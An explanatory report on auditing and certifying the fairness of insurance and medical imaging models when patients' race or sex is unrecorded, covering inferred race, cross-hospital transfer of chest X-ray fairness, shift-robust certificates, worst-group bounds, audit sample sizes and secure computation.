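Xin and colleagues measured how much inferring race distorts a kind of audit that insurance regulators are considering. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for that voter's ZIP code, age group and sex, always for the same car and a clean driving record. Race could therefore affect the premium only through those three factors. They estimated how much more each group paid than white voters, using self-reported race and then inferred race. The estimates are apparently in dollars a month.

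| | Self-reported race | Expected from mislabelling alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The middle column shows what would happen if mislabelled people paid the average premium for their true race. About 22% of the people labelled Black are white, and 11% of those labelled white are Black. Averaging the true differences over everyone with each label gives an excess of $2.08 for the "Black" label and $0.37 for the "white" label, a gap of $1.71.

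The inferred labels doubled that figure and overstated the true gap by 29%, probably because premiums and labelling errors both depend on where people live. For every 1,000 Black voters a ZIP code has beyond what its size would predict, the algorithm's overcount of Black voters there grows by about 224. (The paper defines this error with the opposite sign, but its totals support this reading.) The algorithm tends to label Black voters as white in mostly white areas, where premiums are presumably lower. The labels therefore exaggerate the contrast between neighbourhoods, as in the screening example.

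Even after adjusting for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap for Black voters was still inaccurate, at $2.27 with inferred race compared with $1.74 with self-reported race. The estimates for Asian and Hispanic voters were nearly right.

A health plan should not assume that its own error would have the same direction or size as the error in this study. Everyone of the same age group and sex in a ZIP code has the same premium in the study, so neighbourhood effects were bound to be strong. But neighbours can differ a great deal in whether a doctor controls their blood pressure or misses their cancer. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such audits as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

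### Fair to the inferred groups but not the real ones

A plan might use inferred race to correct a model as well as to audit it. The counterexample in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* shows how this can leave the true groups unequal. In round numbers, take 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and a model that scores them from 0 to 1:

| Score | Members of A | Members of B |
|---|---|---|
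| 0 to 0.5 | 800 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | 600 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 200 | 400 |

The best guess is that everyone who scores below 0.5 belongs to A and everyone else to B, which is right for 90% of people. A developer then adds 0.3 to the scores of the inferred A group and subtracts 0.2 from those of the inferred B group. Both inferred groups now have the same spread of scores, from 0.3 to 0.8, and half of each falls below 0.55. But the people below 0.55 include 400 of the 1,000 real members of A and 600 of the 1,000 real members of B. The correction fails because the 200 members of A who were misplaced in B all had high scores.

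In the paper's other counterexample, the model takes group membership as an input. With the true groups, half of each group scores above 0.625, but with inferred groups, 25% of one group and 50% of the other do. Both examples concern demographic parity. They show only that a correction of this kind is not guaranteed to work, not how often it fails in medicine.

### Assigning a race that a patient did not state

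About one-third of applicants for insurance on the federal Marketplace leave the questions on race and ethnicity blank, according to ASPE, the health department's policy office. Some of them may not want their insurer to know, and a plan that uses BISG assigns them a race without asking. NCQA counts "prefer not to say" as the member's own answer and tells plans to put members' answers ahead of inferences. But it counts a skipped question as unknown, and a plan may then infer the answer.

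Opponents can also argue that wrong labels harm the groups that monitoring is meant to help. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which datasets labelled by various means, including inference, misclassified over 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native. It also reports that poor ethnicity data in Scottish health records hid a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers. A plan with labels that poor could wrongly conclude that it has no gap to fix.

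The categories are also crude. NCQA's reporting form has separate categories for Asian Americans, for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and for Middle Eastern people, but Medicare's algorithm combines the first two and omits the third. If a person's most probable group is multiracial, CMS assigns the second most probable group. An analyst who uses these labels will therefore find almost no multiracial patients, even if there are many.

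An organisation can also use inferred race for other purposes. The Medicare guide calls the probabilities unsuitable for statements about individuals, yet the same file contains a prediction of whether each person prefers survey material in Spanish, based on their probability of being Hispanic. Sending someone an unwanted bilingual letter does little harm, but it is a decision about an individual. The consequences were larger when US regulators relied on inferred race in a series of cases against car lenders, beginning with an $80 million order against Ally Bank in 2013. Republican congressional staff called the method "junk science". Under European data protection law, inferred race may itself count as sensitive data.

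The case for inferring race is that leaving it unrecorded also does harm. NCQA's *Data, Measurement and Equity* argues that inequities "need to be identified, named and confronted" before they can be corrected. NCQA gives the example of colorectal cancer, which is 20% more common among Black Americans than white Americans and has a 40% higher death rate. Differences in screening may explain almost half of the disparity. A plan that never compares screening rates by race cannot know whether it contributes to the disparity.

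A plan also cannot safely limit the comparison to members who reported their race, because they may differ from those who did not. NCQA's guide lists mistrust among the obstacles to collecting race directly. If mistrustful members also skip screenings, and are more common in one group, a comparison based on volunteered answers will understate the gap. The strongest argument for inference is that relying on volunteered answers can also bias the result. But this argument applies only to groups that the algorithm identifies well. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, a plan may take the ethical risks of inference and still learn little about their care.

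NCQA and CMS both propose using inferred race only for populations, not to make assumptions about individual patients. CMS also restricts its file to approved researchers and agencies that sign a data use agreement. NCQA's safeguard is weaker in practice because its auditors are not required to check whether a plan's inferences are accurate or whether the plan uses them only in aggregate.

Xin and colleagues point to an alternative from UK government work, in which a trusted third party holds people's demographic data and runs the fairness test without revealing anyone's race to the insurer. This would replace inferred race with self-reported race, if enough people were willing to provide it. NCQA may eventually require plans to collect a minimum share of their race data directly from members, but so far it has set no minimum.

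## Moving a certified model to a new hospital

A developer that trains a diagnostic model on a research dataset often has records of each patient's sex, age and race, which the health plans lacked. It can measure and narrow the model's fairness gap on those patients, but a hospital without such records cannot check whether the result holds for its own patients.

Hospitals can differ a great deal in their patients' demographics and in how often each finding appears. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares six public chest X-ray collections. In the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, 39.8% of images are labelled "no finding", compared with 10.0% in Stanford's CheXpert. Black patients account for 15.6% of the Boston images and 5.4% of the Stanford ones. Pleural effusion appears in 38.6% of the Stanford images and 5.9% of those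 from Alicante in Spain.

Some of these differences don't invalidate a limit on the TPR gap. At a fixed threshold, a model's TPR for women depends only on what the images of sick women look like. It stays the same if the new hospital has more women, or if more of its women are ill, as long as the images of sick women resemble those at the old hospital. The gap between women and men changes only if the images of sick patients change, for instance because the hospital has a different scanner or sees patients at a later stage of disease.

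### Fairness in Boston did not predict fairness elsewhere

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 neural networks on the Boston images to identify pleural effusion, an enlarged heart, pneumothorax or "no finding". They examined gaps by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined, and compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Two give some groups more weight. Two others penalize the network whenever a second network can recover the patient's group from the first network's internal representation. The fifth averages the network's parameters over the course of training.

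With ordinary training, the rate of missed disease differed by as much as 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, it differed by 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Several alternative training methods closed that gap on the Boston images with little loss of accuracy. But for "no finding", the models with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

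The researchers then ran the models on the other five collections. For each of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, they calculated the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. It was 0.98 for effusion and age, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, where models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were below 0.5. Overall accuracy carried over in every case, so a developer could not have inferred from good accuracy at a new site that a model was still fair there.

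One of their examples ran in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. On the Stanford images, a model wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, women's rate was 3.2 points higher than men's. The preprint of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), gives a formula that splits such a gap into parts:

gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + change in women's rate − change in men's rate

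Women's rate had risen by 3.9 points and men's by 0.8, so almost all of the new gap came from the move. A certificate based on the Stanford images would have been correct for Stanford but of no use in Boston. A hospital can use the formula to see where to look for the cause, but only if it knows which patients are women.

*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), a smaller study of heart MRI, found something similar. Showing a model more examples from the under-represented group narrowed the gap on the original data but not on outside data. Cropping the images around the heart raised performance for both groups on the outside data. The study tried cropping because earlier work had traced most of the difference between ethnic groups to parts of the image outside the heart. A correction aimed at a known cause may well transfer better to new data than a general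 one.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of fetal ultrasound models. Only 27 tested the model on data from another centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 checked fairness, and none set a fairness threshold in advance.

### Does removing demographic information help?

If fairness in Boston is a poor guide to fairness elsewhere, a developer needs another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues tested eight selection rules in 42 settings, each combining an outside dataset, a medical finding and a protected attribute. On average, choosing the model whose internal representation revealed least about patients' groups worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, one that removes this group information also produced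 the smallest average gaps elsewhere. Both approaches suit a developer who has attribute data from the original hospital but not from the new one.

The statistical support is weaker than it looks. The published p-value for the comparison of selection rules, about 10⁻⁹⁴, is far too small to come from 42 settings. The test apparently treated 1,000 resampled averages as separate observations. The evidence about race is also limited, because only the Boston and Stanford collections record patients' race.

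Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) object to invariance as a goal in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* If a representation contains no information about sex, the model must flag the same share of women as of men, even when the disease is more common in men. If 30% of men and 10% of women are ill, such a model's error rates for men and women must add up to at least 20%.

They prefer a weaker requirement, that the representation look the same for sick women as for sick men, and the same for healthy women as for healthy men. This guarantees equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates for women and men. The requirement still holds if the disease becomes more or less common in either group, provided the images of sick and healthy patients in that group stay the same.

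They tested both requirements on Stanford X-rays after removing half of the sick women, which made disease rates more unequal:

| | Ordinary training | Same representation for women and men | Same representation among the sick and among the healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap, edema | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| Equalized odds gap, enlarged heart | 9 points | 5 points | 1 point |
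| Gap in the share of flagged patients who are ill, edema | 8 points | 16 points | 13 points |
| How well the representation reveals sex, edema (AUC) | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Removing information about the protected attribute halved the gap in error rates here, even though Parikh and colleagues argue against it. They suggest that such benefits arise because the methods don't remove all the information, and an AUC of 0.62 fits that explanation. On Dutch census data, where removal was almost complete, the equalized odds gap rose from 5 to 31 points. The two groups' practical advice is therefore more similar than it sounds. Yang and colleagues choose the model that encodes the least information about the attribute, which still encodes some, and Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping only as much as accurate and fair prediction requires.

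Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, partly support removing demographic information. On Stanford images, they erased the information about age, sex and race that a simple linear model could read from two pretrained networks. Before erasure, models built on one network declared sick patients under 40 healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients in the largest age group. Erasure cut this gap to 5.4 points, but with the other network the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. For patients aged 80 and over, the first network's gap changed direction, from 2.7 points below the largest group to 3.5 points above it.

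The two 2026 papers are relevant to whether removing demographic information is a good idea, but neither moved a trained model from one hospital to another, so they don't test the 2024 finding that removing this information helps fairness transfer.

### How an attribute predictor's certificate decays

A certificate based on an attribute predictor also fails if the predictor errs more often at the new hospital, as the chest X-ray section explained. In that section's example, the sex predictor misclassified 15 women as men (U1) and 8 men as women (U0) in every 1,000 patients, and the certified limit was 8.2 points. In the table below, U1 increases and everything else stays fixed. Positive gaps mean a higher TPR for men.

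| U1, per 1,000 patients | Possible gap in TPR | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −8.2 to +2.2 points | 8.2 points |
| 30 | −9.5 to +7.8 points | 9.5 points |
| 50 | −11.3 to +15.6 points | 15.6 points |

The limit rises slowly until U1 reaches about 35 and then much faster, because the worst case changes direction. Up to that point, the worst case is that the model detected disease in all the misplaced women, and beyond it, that the model missed disease in all of them. With U1 at 50, the model could be detecting 91.6% of sick men and only 76.0% of sick women, even though the developer's certificate would have indicated that men were the group more at risk.

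A rise to 50 is large. If half the patients are women, the predictor would have to misclassify 10% of them instead of 3%. But U1 can also rise without the predictor getting worse, because it counts errors on women per patient rather than per woman. If the error rate stayed at 3% and the share of women went from 50% to 75%, U1 would rise from 15 to 22.5.

A developer could publish a table like this one with the certificate. The hospital would then know how much worse the predictor could get before the limit became unacceptable, but it would still need some patients of known sex to check whether the predictor had become that much worse.

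### Guarantees that allow for a shift

Some certificates build the move into the proof. They differ in which changes they allow, and each fails if something else changes.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier et al., 2022) covers the case where only the proportions of certain groups change. Suppose a model detects disease in 85% of sick men and women under 60, but in 80% of sick men and 65% of sick women over 60. If 20% of sick patients of each sex are over 60, the TPR gap between men and women is 3 points. If 60% are, the gap is 9 points. A developer who knows only that the share will be between 20% and 60% can certify a gap of at most 9 points, plus a margin for sampling error.

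The method reweights the patients the developer already has. To imitate the older population, it counts each older patient three times and each younger one as half. The developer specifies shares of all patients, and the formula converts them to shares of sick patients using the disease rates at the original hospital. An algorithm then searches the allowed range for the mix with the highest upper confidence limit on unfairness. If that limit is too high, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

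Reweighting widens the margin. Of 200 sick women at the original hospital, only 40 would be over 60, so reweighting would raise the standard error of the women's TPR from 2.7 to 4.7 points. The guarantee also assumes that patients in the same age group are alike at both hospitals in their images, disease rates and mix of sexes. This assumption is hard to defend for chest X-rays, because Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between X-ray collections even within most demographic groups.

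Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, allow broader changes but certify something different. They look for the population Q on which the model does worst:

maximize the model's average loss on Q, subject to distance(P, Q) ≤ ρ and equal disease rates in every group of Q

Here P is the patient population at the home hospital, and ρ is the largest Hellinger distance the certificate covers. This distance runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations that don't overlap. The loss can be the share of patients the model gets wrong.

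In the simpler version, sick women look the same everywhere, as do sick men, healthy women and healthy men, and only their numbers change. Let k be a group's share of Q and r the share of Q with a given diagnosis, so that equal disease rates make each subgroup's share k·r. With p for the subgroup's share at home and E for the model's error rate in it, the problem becomes:

maximize Σ k·r·E, subject to Σ √(p·k·r) ≥ 1 − ρ²

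The sums run over the four subgroups. Standard software can solve this problem exactly. In an invented example, a model misses 20% of sick men and 35% of sick women, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | Home hospital | Nearest population with equal disease rates | Worst such population within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick men | 150 | 95 | 184 |
| Sick women | 50 | 95 | 224 |
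| Healthy men | 350 | 405 | 266 |
| Healthy women | 450 | 405 | 326 |
| Distance from home | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients the model gets wrong | 12.8% | 13.3% | 17.4% |

The share of sick patients can therefore double within a distance of 0.2. In general, replacing up to 4% of patients with any others keeps the distance within 0.2, and any population within that distance differs from the home population in at most about 28% of its patients.

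The certificate would state that the model is wrong for at most 17.4% of patients, but this does not limit the fairness gap. The difference in TPR is 15 points in every column of the table, and it cannot be worked out from the certified figure. Kang and colleagues show that if the error rate is at most ε among both the sick and the healthy patients in each group, the equalized odds gap is also at most ε. Here that bound would be 35 points, more than twice the real gap.

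The requirement of equal disease rates is another obstacle. Kang and colleagues chose it because perfect fairness on several measures at once is possible only when disease rates are equal across groups. But many diseases are more common in one sex or age group, so the certificate may not cover the hospital that wants to use the model. If ρ in the example were below 0.09, no population would meet the requirement and there would be no certificate.

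The more general version also allows the patients within each subgroup to change, but its limits are looser. Hellinger distance is poorly suited to images, however. If the new hospital's scanner put a mark that never appeared at the original hospital on every X-ray, the distance would be 1, the maximum, even if the mark had no effect on the diagnosis.

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how much patients' data would have to change to turn one population into the other. A small mark on each image would then count as a small change. The certificate limits the equalized odds gap directly. In its strictest form, it allows every patient's data to change by up to a fixed amount and assumes that each borderline decision changes in the direction that widens the gap. For example, if the model only just detects disease in 4% of sick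 women and only just misses it in 3% of sick men, a gap of 5 points in men's favour could grow to 12. The method assumes that the share of each group and diagnosis stays fixed and that the recorded attributes and labels are correct, so it covers a new scanner but not a new mix of patients.

There is little evidence from clinical data. Giguere and colleagues tested their algorithm on US census records and on students at a Brazilian university. Kang and colleagues used six datasets, one of them from the Heritage Health Prize, a contest based on patients' insurance claims. Both teams created the shifts by resampling, so their assumptions about the form of the shift held by design. The tests show that the mathematics works when those assumptions are true, but not how often they hold between two real hospitals. Neither team tested a medical image model.

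### What a hospital without attributes can monitor

Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals continuously monitor a model's performance overall and in each group. A hospital that doesn't know its patients' protected attributes can directly monitor only overall performance, but it has some indirect signals about performance in each group.

The new hospital can check whether its images differ from those used in development. Yang and colleagues passed images from both sources through a pretrained network and tested whether the outputs had the same distribution. The test doesn't require patients' protected attributes or diagnoses. It would quickly detect a new scanner, but it cannot distinguish a harmless change from one that affects only women. It could also miss a change confined to a small group, because the overall distribution would barely shift.

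The new hospital can track the model's overall error rates if it has confirmed diagnoses. It should track missed disease and false alarms separately, because one can change without the other. In the review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, models detected more than 85% of cases in most outside tests, but some lost up to 24% of their specificity. Confirmed diagnoses are harder to get for patients the model did not flag, because doctors may have no reason to test them further.

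Overall rates would have given a partial warning in the move from Stanford to Boston. If women made up the same share of sick patients as of all images, the overall rate of sick patients misclassified as healthy rose by about 2.3 points. The hospital would have known that something was wrong, but not that it mostly affected women. If women's TPR had instead fallen by 5 points while men's rose by 5, and each group made up half of the sick patients, the overall TPR would not have changed.

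Comparing clinics with different patient mixes can provide a further clue to the TPR gap between groups. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that when only the group mix among sick patients changes, the overall TPR changes in proportion to that gap. Suppose a hospital knows from summary statistics that women make up 30% of sick patients in one clinic and 70% in another, and that the model detects 84% of cases in the first and 78% in the second. If only the mix differs, a drop of 6 points for a 40-point rise in the share of women implies a TPR gap of 15 points. But the true gap could be zero if the drop has another cause, such as an older scanner at the second clinic.

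Finally, the hospital can run the attribute predictor and compare the proxy groups. This would detect a model that had become much worse for most women, but it would not detect the failure in the decay example. There, the hospital would see a small gap in women's favour even though the model could be missing sick women at almost three times the rate it misses sick men.

A hospital can check the predictor by looking at the sizes of the proxy groups. If half the patients are women, the predictor labels 49.3% of patients as women when U1 is 15 per 1,000 and 45.8% when it is 50. A hospital that knows the overall share of women could spot the discrepancy. Otherwise, the drop could also mean that fewer women were coming in. The check fails if both kinds of error rise to 50 per 1,000, because they cancel out. The predictor would then label exactly half the patients as women, even though the largest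 possible TPR gap had grown from 8.2 to 26.5 points.

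## Doing without an attribute predictor: worst-group bounds and small audit samples

The limits for chest X-ray models all depended on how often an attribute predictor errs, a rate that a hospital without attribute records can barely check. A developer can do without a predictor by certifying a limit that holds for every group above a certain size, regardless of who belongs to it. Alternatively, the hospital or another party can ask a sample of patients about their attributes and measure the gap directly.

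### A limit that names no group

The worst case from the first section, in which every missed patient belongs to the same group, limits the miss rate of any group. If a model misses 5% of sick patients, a group that makes up a fifth of the sick has a miss rate of at most 25%. With m for the overall miss rate and p for the group's share of sick patients, the general rule is:

group's miss rate ≤ m / p

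If the group makes up no more than half of the sick patients, the same limit applies to the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between it and everyone else. For a group that makes up a twentieth of the sick patients, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. A model would have to detect 99% of all cases to be certified as missing at most 10% in every group that makes up a tenth of the sick patients.

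The rule covers groups for which no predictor exists, such as people with a particular gender presentation, and any combination of groups that is large enough. Its bound doesn't weaken when a disease is rare. Even with a sex predictor that was 97.7% accurate, the TPR gap for pneumonia in the Stanford images could be as large as 100 points. If the developer knew that women and men each accounted for half of the pneumonia cases, and the model detected 80% of all cases, the rule would limit the gap to 40 points (0.2/0.5).

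Hospitals are more likely to know a group's share of all patients than its share of the sick, and the two can differ a lot. If a group makes up 20% of patients but has the disease half as often as everyone else, it makes up only 11% of the sick. With an overall miss rate of 5%, the upper limit on the group's miss rate is then 45% instead of 25%.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a score that grows as predictions get further from the truth, so a model can neglect a small group at little cost. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed minimizing a worst case instead. Their method, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), gives each person a weight w and looks for the weights that make the model look worst:

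worst-case loss = largest possible average of w × loss, where w averages 1 and (w − 1)² averages at most (1/p − 1)²

For p up to one half, the permitted weights include those that count only the members of any one group whose share is at least p. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the average loss in every such group. In practice, training ignores everyone whose loss is below a cutoff and minimizes the average squared excess above it.

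As a certificate, this limit is much looser than m/p. Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed patient and 0 for a detected one. With m at 5% and p at 20%, the formula gives 92%, while m/p gives 25%. The formula gives a higher limit because it allows far more uneven weights than a group of that size requires. Replacing (1/p − 1)² with 1/p − 1 would still cover every such group and would lower the limit to 49%. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can be loose when the loss is either 0 or 1.

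A developer should therefore certify m/p, which falls only if the model misses fewer patients overall. DRO can help a neglected group because it trains on a graded loss that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. But if the retrained model detects more cases in that group and misses more elsewhere, m/p can rise even though the group's care has improved.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on a program that suggests the next word of a tweet. It raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 among the minority of users, who typed tweets in African-American English. But they call the method "unsuitable for high-stakes fairness applications" such as loan decisions, because the people it favours may not belong to any historically disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues similarly note that the worst-off group may consist mainly of misclassified cases. In X-ray data, many of those cases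 could simply have the wrong label.

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid focusing on such outliers. They train two models against each other: a learner that predicts the outcome, and an adversary that uses each person's data and true outcome to set weights that make the learner's loss as high as possible. The learner then adjusts to the new weights. In their experiments the adversary was a simple linear model, so it could give extra weight to broad, recognizable kinds of people but not to scattered individuals.

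The results of adversarial reweighting depended on how well the data revealed people's groups. A linear model could infer race from the remaining data with 90% accuracy on income data, where the AUC for the group with the lowest AUC rose from 0.867 to 0.881. On law school data, the linear model's accuracy was 94% and the lowest group AUC rose from 0.790 to 0.798. On reoffending data, its accuracy was 61% and the lowest group AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.658. Adversarial reweighting therefore seems to suit the same situations as an attribute predictor, although it needs no attribute records for training. It has no proven bound for any group, and it loses accuracy when labels are wrong.

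### Results on medical images

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, tested a related idea on two collections of skin images and one of mammograms. They sorted the images into clusters by appearance and then applied existing fairness methods as if each cluster were a protected group. They used patients' real attributes only to check the results.

With the best-performing method, the average AUC gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.082 when training used the real groups and 0.067 when it used the clusters. Ordinary training left a gap of 0.105. The worst-served group's average AUC also rose, from 0.851 with real groups to 0.869 with clusters, so the gap did not narrow at that group's expense. Another method's gap grew from 0.095 with real groups to 0.106 with clusters.

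These averages cover seven ways of grouping patients, five of which use the same collection of skin images. That collection's test set has only about 1,000 images, split among as many as eight groups by sex and age, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are hard to distinguish from chance.

Masroor and colleagues also prove that no group's average loss can exceed the worst cluster's, provided every group consists of whole clusters. Their own data don't meet this condition, because women make up between 30% and 61% of each cluster in the main skin collection. In the cluster with the smallest share of women, women's average loss could be more than three times the cluster's average. The improvement is an experimental result that a developer could not turn into a certificate.

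*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) used records of each patient's sex to train a model that diagnoses chest CT scans. The paper divided patients into eight groups by sex and diagnosis so that training could give extra weight to women with squamous cell cancer, the rarest group. The average F1 score, which falls with both missed and false diagnoses, rose from 0.795 to 0.809 for men and from 0.758 to 0.822 for women. But with a different value for one training setting, the scores were 0.852 for men and 0.721 for women. A developer without records of sex could not have formed these groups, and could have chosen that setting without noticing the gap.

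Such methods have a mixed record even when the groups are known. *MEDFAIR* (2022) compared eleven algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets, training over 7,000 models. According to *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, methods that do best on one benchmark often do worse than ordinary training in broad comparisons like this one, and some narrow the gap between groups by making results worse for the better-served group.

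### Asking a sample of patients

A hospital that asks sick patients for their attributes can measure the TPR gap without a predictor. For a 95% confidence interval that extends e on either side of the measured gap, the number of sick patients needed in each group is:

n = 1.96² × [TPR₁(1 − TPR₁) + TPR₂(1 − TPR₂)] / e²

With both TPRs near 80% and e at 5 points, n is about 490 sick patients per group. If the measured gap were 3 points, the hospital could certify a limit of 8 points. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side would take about 3,070 patients per group.

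The hospital should question only patients with a confirmed diagnosis, because the TPR is calculated only from patients who have the disease. If the disease affects 2% of patients, finding 490 women with it by questioning everyone would require questioning about 24,600 women. The groups can also differ in size. If one group makes up a tenth of patients with the disease, the same precision requires about 270 of them from that group and 2,460 from outside it.

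Checking many groups takes larger samples. If a hospital makes ten independent comparisons at the 95% level and no real gaps exist, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one false gap. A standard correction for ten comparisons roughly doubles the sample, to about 1,010 sick patients per group. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) describes newer methods whose guarantees hold for all groups at once, but notes that most methods only report uncertainty, without indicating when a hospital should correct the model, keep monitoring or collect more data.

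Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates the group sizes at which this happens for the share of negative predictions, and the same reasoning applies to missed disease. If a model misses 20% of cases overall, it would still have a perfect record on 13 sick patients about 5.5% of the time, so even that result could be luck. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit tool for clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. It also reports how likely the audit is to detect a given TPR difference, so that nobody mistakes a lack of data for evidence of equal performance.

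### How large a gap chance produces

Even a perfectly fair model will usually show some gap in a sample. The table gives the average gap if every group's true TPR is 80%.

| Sick patients per group | Average gap between two groups | Average gap between the best and worst of five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 9 points |
| 490 | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3,070 | 1 point | 2 points |

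Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *FRAME*, trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each pairing of nine image-recognition networks with 13 findings. They compared the gaps between race groups with the gaps that chance would produce in groups of the same size with equal true performance. The median gap in false positive rate (FPR) was 21 percentage points, against 3 expected by chance. The median AUC gap was 0.059, against 0.035. Chance could therefore account for more than half of a typical AUC gap but only a small part of a typical FPR gap.

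Part of the difference between race groups was a difference between hospitals. When the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, no model had a statistically significant AUC gap by race, but the FPR gap was significant for 107 of the 117 models in Boston and 54 in Stanford. The AUCs may still have differed, since a gap in Boston typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant.

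The pattern suggests that the models rank patients about equally well within each race group, but that a single decision threshold affects the groups differently. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically flagged 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of white patients who did not have a given finding. Among patients who had the finding, they detected it in 50% of Hispanic patients and 70% of white patients. An audit that reported only AUC would miss these differences.

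The advice in the chest X-ray section to count patients instead of images matters here too. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients so that any gap was due to chance. A test at the 5% level should then find a significant gap about 5% of the time. For the FPR, the test found one 5.2% of the time when it accounted for multiple images per patient, and 52% of the time when it treated every image as independent.

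The same problem affects published research. Lotfinia and colleagues applied a simpler version of their test to nine earlier studies covering six types of medical imaging. They found that 36 of 49 reported gaps in TPR or FPR were larger than chance would explain, compared with at most one of 34 AUC gaps between patient groups.

### When some patients don't answer

A larger sample reduces chance error but not any bias caused by patients declining to answer. As with the health plans, mistrust could cause such bias. Patients who distrust the hospital may be less likely to answer and may also come in later, when their disease is easier to see on an X-ray. The sample would then understate the model's TPR for a group in which distrust is common.

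The hospital can limit this error because it knows the model's decisions and the diagnoses for everyone, including those who decline to state their sex. Suppose the 900 sick patients in the chest X-ray example are 400 men, of whom the model detected 320, and 500 women, of whom it detected 420. If everyone states their sex, the hospital measures detection rates of 80% for men and 84% for women, a gap of 4 points.

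Now suppose one in ten patients declines, and the volunteers have the same TPRs as before. Among the volunteers, the model detected 288 of 360 men and 378 of 450 women. Of the 90 patients who declined, it detected 74 and missed 16. In the worst case, all 74 are women and all 16 are men. The TPR would then be 288/376 (76.6%) for men and 452/524 (86.3%) for women, a gap of about 10 points.

| Share of patients who answer | Largest possible gap | Largest possible gap if the hospital knows that 400 of the sick are men |
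|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 90% | 10 points | 8 points |
| 70% | 22 points | 15 points |
| 50% | 36 points | 22 points |

These figures leave out sampling error, but they show that a hospital should draw a modest random sample and follow up persistently with those patients, instead of inviting everyone and accepting whoever replies. A random sample of 1,000 sick patients with a 95% response rate supports a much tighter certificate than 20,000 patients with a 50% response rate.

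The hospital can also compare the model's TPR for volunteers with its TPR for those who decline. A large difference would suggest that the volunteers are unrepresentative. Equal TPRs would not rule out selection bias, however, because those who decline could include women whose disease the model detected and men whose disease it missed in proportions that keep the two TPRs equal.

### Letting someone else hold the attributes

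Patients may be more willing to answer if the hospital and the developer never see their answers. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) discusses a proposal by Veale and Binns (2017) to give the attributes to a trusted third party, similar to the UK idea in the section on health plans. Patients would still have to reveal their attributes to that party, and hackers might steal the data. The developer would also have to disclose its model, which it may regard as a trade secret.

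Kilbertus and colleagues instead use secure multi-party computation, which lets two organizations calculate a result from data that neither can read. They designed it for automated decisions in general. A medical version, with a developer and a regulator, would work as follows:

1. Each patient's attribute is coded as 0 or 1. The patient's browser picks a random number, sends it to the regulator, and sends the attribute minus that number to the developer. The arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, as a clock does at 12, so each number on its own looks random.
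2. The patient sends the X-ray and diagnosis to the regulator.
3. The developer and the regulator run a joint calculation on the model, the X-rays, the diagnoses and the two sets of numbers. All intermediate results stay hidden from both.
4. Both learn whether the model meets the fairness requirement. If it does, the regulator also receives a digital fingerprint of the model, from which it cannot reconstruct the model.
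5. A patient who later doubts a decision can ask the regulator to check it. A second joint calculation confirms that the developer has supplied the certified model and shows whether that model gives the same result.

| | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model passed | Patients' attributes, X-rays or diagnoses |
| Regulator | X-rays, diagnoses, whether the model passed, and its fingerprint | Patients' attributes or the model |
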